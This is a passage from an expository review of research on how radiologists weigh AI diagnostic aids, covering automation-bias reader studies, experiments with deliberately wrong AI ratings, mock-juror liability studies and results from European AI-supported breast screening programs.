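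An average over all cases can hide this kind of harm, because an aid can improve the average and still make radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as well as their performance. Hall (2025) reports that the 12 radiologists, who read 150 mammograms, looked longer at lesions when they had the AI and distinguished cancer from healthy tissue slightly better, with no change in sensitivity or specificity.

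### Moving toward the AI's cutoff

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied a larger set of 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Three radiologists followed the Swedish procedure, in which two people read each examination and discuss it if either flags it. They read the set first without AI, then six weeks later with software from the company that made the product Taib's group used. Here a score of 40 or more counted as a flag, a cutoff chosen earlier to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist.

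| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) |

With the AI, the radiologists' results fell between their unaided results and those of the AI alone. They avoided 71 false alarms but found 23 fewer cancers overall, or about three false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

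Nearly all the changes were from "flag" to "clear". The first reader withdrew 66 of 321 flags and the second withdrew 102 of 251, while together they added only six. This was partly because the AI had a strict cutoff for flagging. It flagged 276 examinations and the unaided radiologists flagged 444, so the AI cleared examinations they had flagged far more often than it flagged ones they had cleared.

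The readers were selective about which flags they withdrew. Healthy women accounted for 28% of all the examinations they had flagged without the AI, but 62% of those the first reader withdrew and 69% of those the second withdrew. The readers were also less likely to withdraw a flag when they had seen several signs of cancer or had rated the examination as more suspicious.

The results for architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, resemble the case of the radiologist who sees a faint distortion on an examination the aid has cleared. The first reader withdrew 29 of 100 flags on examinations with this sign, and six of those women had cancer. The second withdrew 17 of 102, and four had cancer. A radiologist with a cost ratio near 100 should not have withdrawn those flags as a group, because roughly one in five of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening,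 the share with cancer would be much lower.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the AI shifts the radiologist's cutoff toward its own, so she makes more of one type of error and fewer of the other. In the second, she makes more errors of every type because she follows bad advice. They think the shift could be useful, since it would make radiologists' cutoffs more alike and could be set to suit the patients. The shift also means that whoever sets the software's cutoff influences how the radiologist weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm.

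There were only three readers, and two of them had co-written the paper and presumably knew what it was meant to test. The direction of the shift is more informative than its size.

### Studies that planted the wrong advice

An AI tends to miss cancers that are hard to see, so radiologists may do badly on the cases it misses partly because those cases are difficult. To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of difficulty, some researchers write the wrong advice themselves. In the best-known example, a 2023 study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

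Radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct on 20% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones on 25%, and very experienced ones on 46%.

In 2026, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues used subtler errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, and they followed the wrong rating 36% of the time. In the other half, they rated the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating, and in 34% of those cases they then switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one.

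The second figure is more worrying. Having radiologists read a case before they see the AI's advice is a common proposal for protecting their independence, but here it made hardly any difference. These radiologists had already reached the right answer and then gave it up, so neither the difficulty of the image nor a failure to look can explain the error.

Both rates fell to about 17% when the AI's rating came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. The heat maps always came in the last of three sessions, so the radiologists may also have grown warier with practice. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong ratings more often than the most experienced (42% against 30% when the AI's rating came first), but there were only two radiologists in each group.

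Neither of these results separates misses from false alarms. A one-category change may make a cancer look less suspicious or a healthy breast look more suspicious, and it may not affect the decision to recall. In the chest X-ray study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, which measured misses separately, radiologists overlooked disease in 3% of readings without AI and in 21% to 33% when the AI had wrongly labeled the image normal, depending on how its results were presented and recorded.

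Pesapane's group recommends training radiologists in the common ways AI fails, which would amount to teaching them behavior descriptions. The group didn't test whether such training works.

### What radiologists assume when nobody tells them

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to report what radiologists believe about an AI aid's errors. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 brain scans. On half of the scans, the AI software had wrongly marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm.

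After the readings, the participants overwhelmingly agreed that sensitivity mattered far more than specificity, because missing an aneurysm could be disastrous. Because they thought the software should be highly sensitive, many trusted that the manufacturer must have optimized it that way, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

The inference is risky because earlier studies put the sensitivity of such systems anywhere from 67% to 100%. Kim and colleagues use an aneurysm prevalence of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and a typical specificity of 83.5%. With these figures, a scan with no marks lowers the odds of an aneurysm to about 1 to 465 if the sensitivity is 91%, but only to about 1 to 124, nearly four times as high, if it is 67%. Vendors and hospitals also do not always tune for sensitivity. In the Swedish study, the mammography software's cutoff matched the specificity of an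 average radiologist, and the software missed 118 of 379 cancers.

The researchers had encouraged this trust. To familiarize participants with the software before the first session, they showed them five scans on which it had correctly found an aneurysm. Showing only successes amounts to a misleading behavior description.

The only software errors the study tested were false alarms, so it can't show whether this belief led anyone to overlook an aneurysm that the software missed. Each experience group produced 30 readings of the wrongly marked vessels. The least experienced group rated 19 of these "certainly not" an aneurysm without the AI and 7 with it. For moderately experienced radiologists the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the most experienced it stayed at 19.

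The mammography readers, by contrast, dismissed more false alarms when they had an AI. This may be because they were experienced and some of the marks they saw carried low scores, whereas the Munich radiologists were told to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The AI did raise the inexperienced group's sensitivity from 69% to 100%, but on a set of scans where it had missed nothing.

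Beliefs based on experience can also go out of date. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists who are used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on images representative of its own patients. These tests would also supply the figures for a behavior description.

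### Weighing the AI's evidence against one's own

In the largest experiment in this section, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023, revised November 2025). For each possible disease, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five chest specialists from another hospital supplied the reference diagnoses, so "correct" here means agreeing with most of these specialists.

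The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the scale. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about, and got worse on cases where they had been confident that the disease was absent.

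To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule. In the notation used earlier, it says

odds with AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)^b × (own odds)^d.

A perfect reasoner would have b = 1 for the AI's evidence and d = 1 for their own. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. An AI output that should have multiplied a radiologist's estimated odds of disease by 9 multiplied them by only 1.8.

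The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease is rare and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. For an average patient, that is high enough to suggest disease. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow should expect the AI to detect it too and give a higher figure, so 30% should lower her own estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered it. The researchers estimate that this mistake led radiologists to adjust their probabilities in the wrong direction in about a fifth of their readings.

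These two mistakes help explain how people can underuse an AI and still be misled by it. The harm comes from radiologists counting the same evidence twice, since giving the AI's advice too little weight would, on its own, only have reduced its benefit.

The low weight would also weaken the effect of behavior descriptions. In the earlier example, learning that an aid's sensitivity was 60% instead of 90% should have made a radiologist judge cancer four times as likely after a "clear". If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, with or without the description, her estimate becomes only 1.4 times as high. She would respond weakly to the warning because she already relied little on the AI. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, since the researchers treated all probabilities below 5% as 5%, and most screened women have a probability of cancer far below that.

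The estimate of 0.26 is also less reliable because some radiologists' stated probabilities were systematically too high or too low. When the researchers corrected the unaided probabilities, b rose to 0.59 and d fell to 0.62. Radiologists then appear to have given too little weight to both sources, and about equally. The conclusion that they double-count evidence still held after the correction, but the claim that they strongly favor their own evidence over the AI's depends on using their stated probabilities uncorrected.

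Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. Their participants did get some training. Before starting, they read how accurate the AI was for each disease and how it compared with radiologists, looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to answer questions about the tool correctly.

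This is close to a behavior description, but it covers diseases instead of groups of patients, and its two measures, accuracy and the area under the curve, don't show which way the AI tends to err. Everyone received the same introduction, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. None of the other reader studies here compared radiologists who knew an aid's error rates, cutoff or weak subgroups with radiologists who didn't.

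Yu and colleagues (2024) studied who benefits from AI, using data from 140 of these radiologists, who had therefore all had the same introduction. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, neither a radiologist's characteristics nor her unaided performance predicted how the AI affected her. This is compatible with the finding that inexperienced radiologists are easier to mislead, because they may lose more when the AI is wrong and gain more when it is right, as the least experienced did in Munich. But the result is a reason to give warnings to all staff, not only junior staff.

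### Which kind of caution radiologists show

These studies give much evidence for only one of the three kinds of caution, self-reliance, and that evidence is mixed. Agarwal's radiologists kept closer to their own opinions than they should have, at least on the uncorrected estimates, while the mammography readers often gave up suspicions they had held without the AI. Differences between the tasks might explain this. A radiologist giving a probability on a slider can move a little toward the AI, but one deciding whether to recall or clear a patient must side with it or against it. The mammography results also mainly concern cases in which the radiologist suspects cancer and the AI doesn't, where giving way to the AI does the most harm.

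Radiologists show little sign of acting on weaker suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities at which participants began to recommend treatment or follow-up to estimate how bad they considered each error. For the two main groups of disease, the median radiologist acted as if a miss were about twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the action threshold at about 33%. Across all the diseases, the median estimate implied that a false alarm was one and a half times as bad as a miss. For breast screening, Abbey and colleagues estimated that a miss was treated as 162 times as bad as a false alarm. The numbers are not directly comparable, because many findings on a chest X-ray are less serious than cancer and no patient was waiting for the answers in Agarwal and colleagues' study. But they do suggest that radiologists' caution about misses depends on the disease and the setting.

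The same experiment included a modest test of stakes. Some participants had a chance to win $120, and more accurate probability estimates improved their odds. The prize did not significantly affect their accuracy. It may have moved their estimates slightly closer to the AI's predictions, but the combined test of its effects was not significant. Both kinds of error counted equally, as in the online experiments.

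Withholding is the least studied. The Munich radiologists could recommend another scan, and the least experienced did so for 21 of the 30 wrongly marked vessels with the AI, compared with 9 without it. They hardly ever asked for the invasive test. A false alarm can therefore lead a junior radiologist to ask for a second look, whereas a miss appears to make a second look less likely. In the Swedish study, the two readers flagged 318 cancers without the AI and 295 with it. Two radiologists discuss an examination only if one of them has flagged it, and discussion dropped 11 flagged cancers each time, so the whole net loss of 23 cancers arose before the discussion.

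## Experiments on blame and legal liability

Nobody could sue the radiologists in these reader studies for a wrong answer. In a clinic, a missed cancer harms the patient and can also lead to a lawsuit and damage the radiologist's reputation. According to *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, doctors' legal incentive to be careful comes mostly from the distress, damage to reputation and lost time that follow a medical incident, none of which their malpractice insurance covers.

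Radiologists have particular reason to worry about misses. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. A woman who is recalled unnecessarily presumably has much weaker grounds to sue than one whose cancer was missed.

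The radiologist's private cost ratio can therefore be higher than her patient's. Suppose a missed cancer is 100 times as bad for the patient as a needless recall, and the radiologist adds another 50 for what a miss would do to her. She will then recall women whose odds of cancer are as low as 1 to 150. If a woman's odds are 1 to 120, recalling her protects the radiologist at the patient's expense. This is defensive medicine, which means ordering extra tests, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to reduce the chance of being held liable. (Fear of a lawsuit could also do some good. If radiologists give too little weight to the harm of a missed cancer, as the experiments with dots and points suggest they might, it would bring them closer to the right threshold.)

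An AI aid adds a new way to be blamed, because the radiologist may have to explain why she disagreed with it.

### When the AI's result stays in the patient's file

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues tested whether storing the findings affects radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each patient whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

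One of the researchers, not an AI, labeled each image "normal" or "abnormal" and deliberately mislabeled 12, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The radiologists first read the images without these labels. In two later sessions, they saw the labels and heard the experimenter read them aloud. The experimenter told them in one of these sessions that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in the other that it would be deleted. In the last session, the results were again to be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labeled abnormal.

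| Session | Missed, of the 4 cancers labeled normal | Sent for CT, of the 8 healthy patients labeled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had suspected the purpose of the study and hadn't noticed whether results were kept or deleted. That left five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers is based on only 20 readings. The "kept" and "deleted" conditions differ by about one reading for missed cancers (p = 0.13) and about two readings out of 40 for false alarms (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that keeping a record matters, much weaker than the evidence that wrong labels mislead radiologists.

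Practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the "kept" and "deleted" sessions, because three radiologists had the "kept" session first and two had the "deleted" session first. The session without AI always came before both, but practice can hardly explain why the radiologists missed more cancers once they had the AI. The session with boxes always came last, when they had already seen every image three times, so the boxes may have helped less than they seem to.

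Fear of a lawsuit would explain the extra false alarms better than the extra misses. Sending a patient home is legally risky if the file will show that the AI called the image abnormal, but ordering a CT carries little risk even if the file will show that the AI called it normal. A radiologist who feared only lawsuits over missed cancers would therefore have no reason to miss more of them when the AI's result was kept. If the increase in misses is real, radiologists may dislike being on record as disagreeing with the AI, or they may see its "normal" result as an excuse.

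Bernstein and colleagues consider the lack of real consequences their study's most important limitation. They think the effects would probably be larger in practice, partly because they chose cases that radiologists were likely to get right unaided. That seems true of the four cancers but not of the eight healthy patients, half of whom would have had a CT even without the AI.

### Whom mock jurors blame

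The same group then asked members of the public whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 people read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, and another 682 read about a missed cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the second patient had an abnormality in the chest and died after the miss delayed treatment. In different versions of each case, there was no AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had flagged it.

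Some participants also learned either the imaginary AI's false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are wrong, here 50%) or its false omission rate (the share of its "clears" that are wrong, here 1%). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
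|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "clears" are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged than for missing one without AI (p = 0.01). When the AI had also missed the bleed, they did not clearly blame her less than without AI (p = 0.33) unless they also learned how rarely its "clears" were wrong. Learning the error rates reduced blame a lot in the brain bleed case but only a little in the cancer case. If the groups were about equal in size, neither reduction in the cancer case can be distinguished from chance. The researchers suggest that jurors may have reacted to how severe they thought each outcome was.

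Even without an AI, more than half of the jurors sided with the patient. Hindsight probably contributes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find a miss hard to excuse once someone has pointed out the abnormality and they can see it. An AI's flag may strengthen that impression, since it shows that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

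These percentages limit how much the legal penalty for disagreeing with an AI should change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose she cared only about losing in court, and every missed cancer led to a trial. A flag in the file would raise her chance of losing from 65.2% to 78.7%, making the miss about 21% worse for her than without AI. For the brain bleed, the increase is 29%. But a flag from the aid in the earlier mammography example multiplies the odds of cancer by 9, so she has far more reason to heed it as evidence than as a legal threat. The legal threat would be greater if patients were more likely to sue when they found a dismissed flag in the file, which a mock trial can't measure.

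### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 the group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* with 282 participants. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study's case, in which a 50-year-old had signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

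In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After the single read, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after the double read. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Participants may have given her credit for forming her own opinion first or for looking twice, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

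A double read may do more to protect radiologists from blame than to protect patients from errors. In the Milan experiment, rating the mammogram first did little to stop radiologists from adopting the AI's wrong ratings. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether a double read reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Baird thinks the incentives now discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI at all. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. This is plausible, but the jury experiments measure what the public thinks of radiologists, and the only evidence here on how radiologists respond to that opinion is the small chest X-ray study.

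### When the radiologist knew about the weakness

The mock jurors read error rates for the whole AI, not for a subgroup, so applying these results to behavior descriptions requires some inference. The kind of error a description concerns also matters.

Suppose a manufacturer warns that its aid often raises false alarms over surgical scars. A radiologist dismisses a flag on a scar, and the patient turns out to have cancer. This radiologist is in a similar position to the one in the mock trial whose jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were wrong. The published warning would probably help the radiologist's defense, although the information given to jurors had a small effect in the mock cancer case.

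A warning that an aid misses cancers in dense breasts helps the radiologist less. If the aid clears a dense breast and she recalls the woman anyway, her worst possible error is recalling a healthy woman, so she hardly needs legal protection. If the aid flags a dense breast and she clears it, the warning doesn't excuse her if she misses a cancer, because it concerns the aid's misses, not its flags.

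A warning that an AI aid misses cancers in dense breasts could hurt a radiologist in court if she accepted the aid's negative result for a dense breast and the patient had cancer. The patient's lawyer could argue that the manufacturer had warned her about exactly this failure. No published experiment appears to test how jurors judge a clinician who followed an AI where she knew it was weak, and the existing results can support opposite predictions.

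Jurors were more lenient when they learned that 1% of the AI's "clear" results were wrong (its false omission rate). Baird and colleagues think that any reminder that AI is imperfect makes people more forgiving of radiologists. If so, a warning that the AI is unreliable in dense breasts should also help the radiologist. But jurors may have reasoned that if an AI whose "clear" results are right 99% of the time missed a bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see, or that trusting such an AI was reasonable. In that case, the warning about dense breasts would remove the radiologist's excuse. The researchers could separate these explanations by giving different jurors different false omission rates.

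The choice of statistic could matter as much as the aid's weakness. In the earlier table of 1,000 screened women, the aid's false omission rate is 0.2%, and it would be only 0.4% in dense breasts with a sensitivity of 50%. The radiologist's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the aid's "clears" are right more than 99% of the time in dense breasts, and the patient's lawyer could truthfully say that it misses half the cancers there. The false discovery rate depends just as much on prevalence. It is 94% for the same aid, so the 50% in the mock trial would be very good for breast screening.

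Experiments on treatment advice suggest that people are fairly lenient toward doctors who follow a wrong AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to rate the reasonableness of a doctor's decision about a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who rejected it scored no higher than those who accepted it (4.55 compared with 5.09).

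Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. American participants again rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, but the gap had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7 (5.45 against 4.74). The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Their gap was also 0.7 points (6.03 against 5.31), so the preference for doctors who follow AI isn't confined to laypeople.

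Neither experiment involved an AI with a known weakness. Tobia and colleagues told participants that the AI had all the relevant approvals, and in both experiments the hospital used the AI routinely. A published warning could change what people consider reasonable. In the 2026 brain bleed study, participants read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. If radiologists ordinarily know that an aid is weak in dense breasts, a jury might expect that knowledge of every radiologist who uses it.

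The law is still uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. It cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, and adds that the manufacturer may be liable if an AI system fails or malfunctions. A manufacturer that had warned that its system was less reliable on dense breasts might argue that a cancer missed there resulted from a known limitation, not a malfunction, which would leave more of the blame with the radiologist.

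*Augmentation or erosion?* advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. A radiologist might write that the aid is less reliable in dense breasts, so she looked again and found nothing suspicious. If the patient later turned out to have cancer, the note would be evidence of careful work, but it would also prove that the radiologist had known about the weakness.

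## AI aids in routine radiology

According to Brady and colleagues, radiologists have worked for about 30 years with computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Programmers of this older software had to define in advance the shapes, sizes and textures it should look for. Early reader studies were promising, but in large comparisons of mammograms read with and without the software in US practice, radiologists who had it did not clearly find more cancers. A common explanation is that it marked so many harmless spots that radiologists stopped paying attention to its marks. Good reader studies are therefore not enough to recommend today's AI, but since 2021 several European screening programs have also tried it on the women they screen.

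### Four screening programs

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* explains. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination.

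Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

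PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use software with AI support. The AI tags an examination "normal" if it finds cancer very unlikely. If a radiologist clears an examination that the AI scores as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the decision or reject the alert. The software shows no AI result for all other examinations.

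Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some liked to read the "normal" examinations with it and then switch to other software for the rest. The researchers therefore had to correct for these choices. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with AI than without (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000 women). After it, the rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 against 38.3).

In the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI assessed each examination, and a flag from any of them led to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study in Aberdeen called GEMINI. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the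 AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman but the AI recommended recall, colleagues reviewed the examination.

The table compares results with and without AI. The MASAI recall and detection rates come from an interim analysis of 80,033 women, summarized in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

| Study | Role of the AI | Women | Recalls, with and without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI |
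|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Decides whether one or two radiologists read, and marks suspicious areas | 105,915 | 2.2% and 2.0% | 6.1 and 5.1 | 1.55 and 1.76 |
| PRAIM | Tags normal examinations and issues alerts | 461,818 | 3.7% and 3.8% | 6.7 and 5.7 | Not yet reported |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two radiologists | 55,581 | 4% fewer with AI | 4.7 and 4.5 | Not yet reported |
| GEMINI | Checks women whom two readers cleared | 10,889 | 11% more with AI | 10.7 and 9.7 | Not yet reported |

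All four programs found more cancers with AI, and recalls did not rise much except in GEMINI. But these results are for whole programs, and a program can improve even if its radiologists often trust the AI when it is wrong.

### What became of the AI's flags

ScreenTrustCAD shows most clearly how radiologists treat an AI's opinion compared with a colleague's, because both opinions lead to the same discussion. The first two columns of figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the third is their product.

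| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists recalled women flagged by a single colleague three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, even though the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Women flagged by both the AI and one radiologist were much more likely to have cancer than women flagged by two radiologists, but less likely to be recalled.

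These percentages may reflect under-reliance on the AI, but they could also arise if every decision was right. For example, among 1,000 examinations that only the AI flagged, it might have marked a calcified artery or an old scar in 954 and something that looks like a tumor in 46. Radiologists who recalled only those 46 women would have a very low recall rate and find cancer in many of them, without having ignored any useful advice. The Stockholm researchers make the related point that the AI's flags may rest on signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

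The Aberdeen results suggest that many of the AI's flags are easy to dismiss. The AI recommended recall for 1,345 women whom the usual readers had cleared. After another look, radiologists recalled 55 of them (4.1%), and 11 of the 55 had cancer (20%). Both percentages are close to those in Stockholm, despite the different software and country. Of the 1,290 women they did not recall, 54% had mammograms showing no notable change since the last examination, 30% had marks on features that looked benign, and 7% had calcified blood vessels.

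Reviewers also practically had to reject most flags. The AI flagged about one woman in seven for recall, while *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* cites a recommendation that European programs recall no more than 5% of women. Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. These reviews led to seven recalls in 848 examinations, but three of the seven women had cancer.

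The AI's flags sometimes changed readers' minds. Readers had already discussed four of the 11 women with cancer and decided against recall before they knew the AI's findings. De Vries and colleagues do not yet know how many of the 1,290 women who were not recalled had cancer, because follow-up for interval cancers takes three years.

The same question is open in Germany. PRAIM radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 examinations they had just cleared. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted ones led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of these women had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women. (The researchers state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway.)

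A small number of cancers among the rejected alerts would be enough to make rejecting them a mistake. If missing a cancer is 162 times as bad as a needless recall, the ratio Abbey and colleagues inferred from US screening, recalling all 1,156 women would have been better than recalling none if at least eight had a cancer that further tests would have found. At a ratio of 24, which is closer to the trade-off in the Norwegian simulation, at least 47 would need to have had one. The accepted alerts led to 204 diagnoses among slightly fewer than 1,156 women, so the rejected alerts could include enough cancers to reach either threshold. The researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

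### Flags that turned out to be right

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, avoided the wait by using old mammograms from two London screening centers that already had more than three years of follow-up. They replaced the second reader's opinion with the output of Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it, as they would at their own center. This was a reader study, since no patient's care depended on the decisions, but it was realistic and large, with 45,602 women after exclusions.

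The pairs overruled the AI's flags on 93 women who had cancer. Routine screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round, about three years later. If the pairs had accepted the flags, they might have diagnosed up to 80 of the women earlier.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential to find cancers early. Among women who later had interval cancers, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32%, but only 9% were still due for recall after arbitration. With two human readers, the share fell from 15% to 6%.

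The pairs had good reasons to overrule many flags. When the AI was the second reader, arbitration spared roughly 3,860 healthy women a recall but dismissed about 117 cancers. That is 33 needless recalls avoided for each cancer dismissed, compared with about 42 when both readers were human. The pairs therefore dismissed somewhat more cancers for each needless recall avoided when the AI was involved, but the difference is not large. Many of the dismissed cancers might have been too small for further tests to confirm at the time.

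The AI's marks were often in the wrong place. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only other parts of the breast. A reader who found nothing in the marked area and dismissed the flag was right about the mark but missed the cancer. She could hardly have done better without knowing that the AI's overall verdict can be correct when its marks are wrong. This would be a useful behavior description, because readers would then know to search the rest of the breast before dismissing a flag.

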